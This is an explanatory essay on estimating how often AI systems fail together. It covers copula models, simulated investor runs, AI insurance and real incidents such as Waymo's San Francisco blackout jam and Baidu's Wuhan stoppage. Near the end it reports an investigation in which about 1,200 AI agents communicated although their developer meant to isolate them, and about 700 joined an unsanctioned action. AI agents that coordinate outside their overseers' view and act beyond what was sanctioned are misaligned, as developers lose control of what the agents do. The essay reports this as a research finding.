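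Some of the assumptions also don't work as intended. The lognormal distribution is meant to represent extreme forecasting errors, but its mean is 3.7, while the AI's ordinary errors have an average size of about 8. Most of the "extreme" errors are therefore smaller than ordinary ones. The published average of 13 without AI is the sum of 0, 10 and 3.1, so the total must include forecast errors with their sign, which means a forecast error of −20% cancels 20 units of delay. Much of the fall from 11% to 5% comes from assuming that AI narrows the spread of forecast errors.

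The example gives the distribution of the total, not the probability that two steps fail together. That probability is very sensitive to the dependence the analyst assumes. If picking and delivery each had a 2% chance of an extreme delay on a given day and were independent, both would have one on the same day about once in seven years. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about once in ten months under a Gaussian copula and about once in five or six months under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. A year of records would contain about seven extreme delays in each step, which is enough to check the 2% roughly but not to distinguish between the two copulas.

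Where there are no records, Perrier suggests asking a language model to invent some. The analyst would ask for, say, five typical forecast errors of an AI system and fit a distribution to them. More answers would make the fit look more precise, but they would show only what the language model tends to write. Because the analyst asks about each step separately, the answers also contain no information about how the steps fail together.

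### Dependence that arises from interaction

When AI systems react to one another, the analyst doesn't have to choose a dependence, because it develops as they interact. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (whose views it does not represent), simulated 30 AI investors who could each withdraw from an investment fund or stay. The fund had 20 other investors, who always stayed. An investor who withdrew received 1. If W investors withdrew, each one who stayed received

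2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy. The factor 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, so every withdrawal hurts those who stay. Below a θ of 0.5, withdrawing is always best. Above 0.77, staying is best even if everyone else leaves. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. At 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do.

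Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action by trial and error. They trained for 500,000 rounds. A single Q-learner in the fund correctly switched from withdrawing to staying at a θ of about 0.5. A group of 30 switched at about 0.56, so between those values all 30 withdrew even though each would have stayed if it were alone.

If we count a withdrawal as a failure whenever the fund is worth holding, each algorithm's failure rate in that range is zero when tested alone, but the joint failure probability is 1 when the algorithms are tested as a group. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds still hold, but only for failure rates measured while the systems interact.

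Adding default risk had a much larger effect. The fund now had a probability θ of paying the full rate to those who stayed, and otherwise paid them nothing, which left the average return unchanged. The Q-learners nevertheless learned to withdraw together at most values of θ, even when the economy was strong. At a θ of 0.9, staying was worth 1.8 on average if everyone stayed and 1.18 if all the others left, but they still withdrew for a certain payment of 1.

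Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. The algorithms used the update

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff,

so each default cut the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Six defaults in a row would take it from 1.8 to below 1. The algorithm would then withdraw, and would find out what staying pays only when it experimented, which it did less and less often as training went on.

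It is hard to say how much of this comes from interaction. Each withdrawal lowers the payoff for those who stay, which pushes them towards withdrawing. But there is also a common cause, because a default hits all the remaining investors at once and all 30 investors use the same learning rule. Testing a lone Q-learner that faces default risk would help separate the two effects, but the lone investors described above faced no such risk.

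The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. Each copy received a description of the game and decided independently. Default risk hardly affected them, because they compared average payoffs. But at intermediate values of θ, some withdrew and others stayed, although all had received the same instructions. In their reasoning, some expected everyone to stay, some expected everyone to leave, and some assumed that each choice was equally likely.

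The researchers then gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. All the copies now adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their estimate fell below a threshold, which is about 0.57 by the paper's formula. When the estimates could be off by 0.05, a run at a θ of 0.55 ended with 16 copies withdrawing and 14 staying. When the estimates were accurate to within 0.01, nearly all the copies switched from staying to withdrawing at almost the same θ. More accurate information can therefore make simultaneous withdrawals more likely, because errors in the estimates are less likely to lead the copies to different decisions.

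To get a joint failure probability from these results, we also need to know how often each value of θ occurs. In the theory behind the experiment, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, all 30 Q-learners would withdraw needlessly about 6% of the time without default risk. With default risk, they would do so almost 50% of the time if they withdrew at every θ below 1. Real economies don't follow a uniform distribution, and real investors use many kinds of software. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which reports a similar set of simulations, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. The fund experiment is better evidence that interaction can create joint failures than of how common they will be.

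### What insurers need to know

Insurers have reason to estimate joint failures because many claims in the same year can bankrupt them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 150. Suppose instead that half of the risk comes from a fault in a model that all the firms use. In 199 years out of 200 there are about 50 claims, and in the other year there are 10,000. Each firm's risk and the average number of claims are unchanged, but the insurer needs far more capital.

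Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give reasons to expect such years. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one could affect thousands of policyholders. A new version of a model also changes how every copy behaves at once, whereas a firm's employees don't all change overnight. Past claims are a poor guide to this risk because the tasks that agents can complete alone have been doubling in length about every four months. If an insurer fits its risk model to two years of claims, most of that data will come from agents that are no longer used.

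They also estimated that AI incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the estimate is right, it describes only single failures. In the example of the 10,000 firms, an 80% fall in independent claims would reduce an ordinary year's total from 50 to 10 but leave the disastrous year's total unchanged.

An insurer can limit its exposure to a storm by covering houses in different places. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that spreading risk this way is harder for AI because the same model serves many industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Buying from different AI companies may not help enough either. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* describes a University of St. Gallen study for the insurer Zurich,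 which distinguishes concentration risk, where many firms depend on the same provider, model or cloud service, from correlation risk, where separate models fail for similar reasons, such as shared training data or similar design. Correlation risk often becomes visible only after the models fail.

A list of suppliers would not reveal the second risk, but Chen's experiments suggest that it is real. Models from different companies made errors that were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same company.

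The study used 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Colleagues who read the same reports and attend the same meetings tend to make the same mistakes, so their 36 interviews provide less evidence than interviews with 36 unconnected people. If the errors in their judgements had a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 36 would be about as reliable as the average of two independent experts.

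Other researchers have tried to list ways that many claims could arise at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings to identify five mechanisms that could cause losses to accumulate across several types of insurance. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* groups possible catastrophes into six families of events. Such lists help an insurer find policies that could lead to claims at the same time. To price those policies, the insurer also needs to know how often each event would occur and what share of its customers it would affect.

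Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, has examined which AI risks can be insured. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he sees operational errors with clear causes and limited losses as manageable, along with some liability claims and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Failures that hit many organisations together are much harder to insure, as are losses with unclear responsibility and extreme events with little history. He found that reported incidents and lawsuits had grown by 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. He warned against treating these rates as estimates of losses, because more people are using AI and the databases have changed.

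Eling recommends low policy limits and prices based on scenarios. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an AI company whose model the customer uses. This exclusion protects the insurer from the year with 10,000 claims by leaving those losses with the customers. Applying it still requires detailed logs to show whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in what the customer built on it.

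### A $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues are also the source of the best-known figure in this debate. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. The larger loss would follow as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted and investors pulled out. Their precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which terrorism insurance collapsed and construction projects stalled until the government stepped in.

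The report's summary assumes that the disaster causes $100 billion in losses. It does not derive that figure from a loss model, such as a number of affected firms multiplied by an average loss, or give it a probability. Reaching that total would take 100,000 firms losing $1 million each, or 1,000 firms losing $100 million each. The report estimates US losses from the 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion in today's money, and those from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at some tens of billions. A $100 billion disaster is therefore imaginable, but not necessarily likely.

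In press coverage, Rosanes calls the figure a risk scenario and not a forecast in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, while PYMNTS presents it as an estimate in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

The report does explain how it reached another figure, the roughly $200 billion of US output that could depend on what insurers do. The researchers start with an economy of $30 trillion growing by 2% a year, which reaches $36.57 trillion after ten years. They apply an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will add 5.4%, or $1.97 trillion. They then assume that this contribution is proportional to the country's score on an index of AI readiness, now 0.77, and that insurance could move the score to between 0.71 and 0.79. The difference between those two scores is worth about $205 billion. This is an estimate of growth gained or lost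 over a decade and does not include a catastrophe, so it cannot support the $100 billion figure.

Several of the people behind these warnings work for companies that sell insurance. The lead author and three others are at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and others are at the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Rune Kvist, one of the AIUC authors, has predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Zurich commissioned the St. Gallen study. The Lloyd's of London market already offers cover for losses from AI hallucinations, according to PYMNTS.

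Insurers have different interests. One that sells AI cover gains if customers think the risk is large but manageable, while one that wants to exclude AI from its policies gains if regulators think the risk is unmanageable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions. But insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, so they have a reason to be careful that most commentators lack.

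### Asking experts about dependence

Experts can identify a shared cause before it has produced any failures. For example, an engineer may know that two AI services use the same document index. If the index has never gone down, this dependence would not show up in records of past failures. It is harder to estimate from that knowledge how likely the two services are to fail together.

People underestimate the probability that two failures occur together when they multiply the failure rates as if they were independent, but a vivid story can make them overestimate it. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman who had been politically active as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters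 made a similar mistake. One group assigned a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet relations than another group assigned to the break alone.

People can make the same error when they judge AI catastrophe scenarios. The trillion-dollar loss requires a disaster and then an economic slowdown, so it must be less likely than the disaster alone, even though explaining how the slowdown would happen makes the scenario more convincing.

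Asking experts for a conditional probability instead of a joint one may help. In the running example, two systems each fail on 1 task in 1,000, so an expert estimating the joint probability directly must pick a number between zero and 1 in 1,000, and few people have any feeling for such numbers. The question "If the first system failed on 100 tasks, on how many of them would the second fail too?" is easier to think about. An answer of 8 gives a joint probability of 80 in a million, close to the true 81.

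Asking an expert both how often B fails when A fails and how often A fails when B fails provides a check. Suppose system A fails on 1 task in 1,000 and system B on 1 in 100. If B fails on half of the tasks that A fails, both fail on 5 tasks in 10,000, so A must fail on 5% of the tasks that B fails. An expert who answers 20% to the second question has implied that both systems fail on 2 tasks in 1,000, which is twice as often as A fails at all. The interviewer can point out the contradiction and ask the expert to reconsider, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

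Another approach is to go through the possible causes one at a time. If the causes don't overlap, and the two systems fail independently once we know which cause is present, then

P(A and B) = sum over causes of P(cause) × P(A given cause) × P(B given cause).

This approach suits engineers, who know more about servers and document indexes than about correlations. Its weakness is that the sum leaves out any cause nobody mentions. Experts who forgot the shared server in the running example would estimate 81 joint failures in a million tasks instead of 180.

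Experts can also set the correlation in a copula by answering a question about everyday errors, such as "When the first system's error is larger than usual, how often is the second's larger than usual too?" If "usual" means the median, then for both the Gaussian and the t copula the answer should be

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. An answer of two-thirds implies a correlation of 0.5, and an answer of three-quarters implies 0.71.

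That small difference matters a lot for rare failures. If each system fails on 1 task in 1,000, the Gaussian copula gives about 54 joint failures per million tasks for the first answer and about 170 for the second. The choice between a Gaussian and a t copula can matter even more, and an expert who judges everyday errors perfectly may still not know which to use.

Such judgements are hard to check, because a joint failure that experts expect once in 200 years will probably not occur during their careers. Trout and colleagues give an encouraging example from the early nuclear industry, where insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years and a government report estimated one per 20,000. A later study judged the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude, but that conclusion depends on what counts as serious. Sornette and colleagues' count of core-damage accidents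 implies a rate between one per 2,000 and one per 5,000 reactor-years. By that measure, the insurers' estimate was about 5 to 12 times too high and the government's was 4 to 10 times too low.

For AI systems, it is easier to test experts on failures that happen often. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, predicted that using a different vendor would help, but their missions did not support this. Experts could also predict how often B fails when A does, and the analyst could then check their predictions by observing about 100 failures of A, enough to measure the true rate to within ten percentage points. Experts who predict common failures well may still be wrong about rare ones, but if they predict common failures badly, the analyst has good reason to use a wider range.

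## Recorded cases of simultaneous failure

Recorded incidents can reveal causes that experts and simulator builders overlook, though there are too few to measure how often AI systems fail together. The best-documented case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets during a power cut.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request to a human assistant to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

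Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area affected by the blackout. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were at least 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing.

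Neither Waymo's records nor the city's measure the jam well. Waymo's 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic. The city's count is probably too low, because staff were too busy with the emergency to record everything. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFCTA's summary also reported the stops as if each were a separate car, giving a total of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as had been in the area.

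The effect on an ambulance depends on how many cars are blocking its route at the same moment. Waymo has not published when, where or for how long each car stopped, so outsiders cannot calculate that number even for the best-documented case.

### Why testing one car would miss the failure

As its designers intended, each waiting car asked for help when it reached a dark signal and stayed where it was until somebody answered. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). A tester who sent a single car through a thousand dark signals would have seen it get a prompt answer every time.

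The trouble came from sharing the assistants. Suppose 20 assistants serve the cars in the blackout area and take one minute per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. If N cars each drive for T minutes between requests, then once all the assistants are busy, the number of cars waiting in the queue is about

N − 20 × (T + 1).

If the result is negative, there is practically no queue. The table applies the formula to different fleets. The figures are illustrative, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took.

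| Cars in the area | Driving time between requests | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | None | None |
| 100 | 10 minutes | None | None |
| 800 | 60 minutes | None | None |
| 800 | 30 minutes | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 800 | 10 minutes | 580 | 29 minutes |

If each car sends a request every ten minutes, the queue starts to grow at about 220 cars. A test with 100 cars would therefore not reveal the problem, nor would years of ordinary driving with 800. This fits Waymo's statement that its confirmation procedure, dating from its early deployment, had worked in smaller outages. It also supports a proposal by Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, reported by Cyprus Mail, that operators should meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

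The size of the shortage of assistants is hard to judge because Waymo would not tell the city how many it has on duty for each car in operation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that Waymo had about 70 assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its whole fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each assistant even if all 70 were on duty at once.

The shortage of assistants may not have been the only problem. The legal scholar Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than the shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to proceed while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. A simulator therefore needs each car's position and the order of the answers, as well as the number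 of requests and assistants.

Waymo's hotline for first responders failed while the cars were stuck. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, so the two failures were not independent.

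Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes during an earlier emergency brought no effective response and the mayor had to text Waymo. The blackout also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 pm, but those cars still had to drive through the dark streets. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so a simulator should not assume that suspending the service clears the roads at once.

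Waymo can now tell all its cars that a region has lost power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quoted a Waymo director as saying that cars then don't need to ask for help at dark signals. This should greatly reduce the queue of requests, but a wrong message about an outage could now affect every car in the region. A simulator fitted to the December data would describe a procedure Waymo no longer uses.

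### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. No injuries were reported, though other drivers hit some of the stopped cars.

Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If each of 1,000 cars had a 1% chance of breaking down that evening, independently of the others, about ten would break down, and the chance of 100 or more breaking down would be less than 1 in 10^60. The number of breakdowns is therefore enough to show that they had a common cause, but not what the cause was.

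In the most specific explanation, from ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and then followed a rule, meant to minimise risk, to stop where they were. A passenger's account partly supports this, since customer service told him there was a network fault. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

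If the commentary is right, hiring more assistants would have helped in San Francisco but not in Wuhan. A simulator of the Wuhan fleet would need to model cloud connection failures, how many cars each one affects, and what a car does when it loses contact. It would also need a map, because stopping in place is much more dangerous on an expressway than on a quiet street. A draft Chinese standard would require automated cars to handle lost communication or failed remote help on their own.

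It isn't clear why the other cars kept going. Many may have been off the road, or the fault may have affected only part of the network. The beta-factor model needs adjusting to fit this case because, in its simplest form, a common cause disables every copy.

The consequences in Wuhan lasted much longer than in San Francisco, where Waymo resumed most of its service the next day. Baidu suspended its Apollo Go service in Wuhan, and The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported that regulators had stopped issuing new licences to any company. Apollo Go returned to some of the city's suburban districts in August. Its failure rates from before the suspension may not apply there, because traffic is lighter and Baidu has had four months to change the software.

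### The US outages of November 2026

People disagree about whether a series of American outages in November 2026 had a common cause, whereas nobody disputes that the cars in each city stopped for a common reason. On 12 November, Microsoft services including Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot went down. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. Failures at the bank JPMorgan Chase and at United Airlines followed on 16 November, and Apple's services went down on 17 November.

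The companies and officials gave a different cause for each outage. In a preliminary report, Microsoft attributed its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed for months, extra traffic after a network change, and reduced server capacity (Outlook India, *US Outages 2026*, 2026). Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause. The FAA's communications failed after a contractor, L3Harris, installed a router in Arkansas. L3Harris later traced the failure to router incompatibility after a circuit upgrade (Neal, *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*, 2026). Chase reported a software bug, and Apple reported a faulty internal update.

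Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the incidents were individually unrelated. He also repeated an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs which rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems, but gave no technical evidence. *The Guardian*'s reporting, summarised in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), offers a more plausible link. AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, so engineers make more rushed changes, and more of them go wrong. Senator Mark Warner also blamed rushed software patching, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026).

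Hurried patching could have contributed to all the outages even if none of them caused another. If it doubled every company's chance of an outage, investigators would still find a different fault each time, but a week with many outages would become much more likely. Similarly, hard tasks make two AI systems fail together even when neither influences the other.

An analyst testing whether the cluster exceeds chance first has to decide what counts as an outage, preferably without looking at the November outages. Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, counted about eight in six days. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists four, but starts on 20 October with a Google Cloud failure in London. The Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* adds Amazon's cloud service and Anthropic's AI model Claude. Choosing the dates and the threshold after seeing the outages can make the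 cluster look more or less remarkable.

The analyst then needs the usual rate of such outages and has to allow for all the other weeks in which a cluster could have occurred. Statisticians do this with a scan statistic, the largest number of events in any window of a given length. The table gives approximate probabilities of eight or more outages within six days if outages occur independently at a constant rate.

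| Average number in six days | In one window chosen beforehand | At some point in a year | At some point in 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.02% | 5% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 27% | 98% |

The last column is relevant because TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found this was probably the worst run of outages in 13 years. Any 13-year period has a worst week. A cluster of eight outages in six days is almost certain to occur in 13 years without any common cause if the average is two every six days, but it is surprising if the average is one. A slightly broader definition of an outage could easily double the average, though it would also add to the count for November.

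Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received more US reports that week than in any other week of the past year, but a few other weeks had more services with problems. Reports are not independent, because one Microsoft failure can prompt thousands of them. They therefore measure how many people the outages affected better than how many outages there were.

Even a cluster of outages too large to be chance would not show that AI-related changes caused it. An analyst could test that by checking whether outages rose more at companies that sped up their patching than at similar companies that did not. If the pressure to patch were the cause, outage rates should also stay higher for as long as it lasted. Downdetector's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. That counts against a lasting rise, though a general count could hide one at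 the companies that patch fastest. Apple's update looks like the kind of accident that hurried changes would cause, but Microsoft's defect fits less well because it was months old.

The case still suggests that a simulator should include how often companies change their software and which platforms they share. The timing of outages matters too. Copilot and Claude both had outages between 12 and 16 November, but a firm that used one as a backup for the other would have lost both only if the outages overlapped.

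### What a few incidents can support

Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) called Wuhan the second mass robotaxi failure in a little under four months. Suppose the number of such failures in a period follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. A 95% interval for the expected number μ then runs between the values at which a count of two would be surprisingly high or surprisingly low:

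1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.24

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 7.2.

The upper limit is 30 times the lower one, and that range accounts only for random variation. The period was also chosen to begin with one failure and end with the other. Two failures in the 101 days from San Francisco to Wuhan work out to about seven a year, but if they were the only two in two years, the rate would be one a year.

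Selective reporting widens the range further. If only half of all mass failures become public, the interval for the true number is about 0.5 to 14. Robotaxis that block a street are hard to hide, but companies may still withhold the details. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to release its number of stops, which it treated as a trade secret. Waymo published the number three weeks later. When a coding model makes an error and its reviewer misses it, there may be no public sign.

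Fleets are also growing, so past counts understate the present risk. Dividing failures by the number of cars doesn't correct for this, because the risk is not proportional to fleet size. In the queue example, 200 cars cause no jam and 800 cause a severe one. The risk also depends on whether the company hires assistants as fast as it adds cars.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated although their developer meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the same unsanctioned action. Because instances of one model can influence one another, an analyst should count the whole episode as one observation, however many agents took part. Treating the agents as independent trials would put the chance of an agent joining at between 56% and 61%. A simulator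 must also include the agents' channels of communication to account for this influence.

Lists of incidents also leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. To estimate how likely a blackout is to stop a fleet, an analyst needs to know how many blackouts the fleet has been through, how large they were, and how many cars were on the road each time. Without such records, regulators have to rely partly on invented emergencies, as insurers do with catastrophe scenarios. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and a co-author have proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulations of different emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive.

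Detailed records of a single incident could make those simulations more realistic. San Francisco has asked the state to release the number, duration and location of Waymo's stops. If the records also included the time of each request and answer, researchers could fit a simulator to data from the afternoon of the blackout, when the cars were still handling it, and check whether the simulator predicts the jam that began at about 5 pm.
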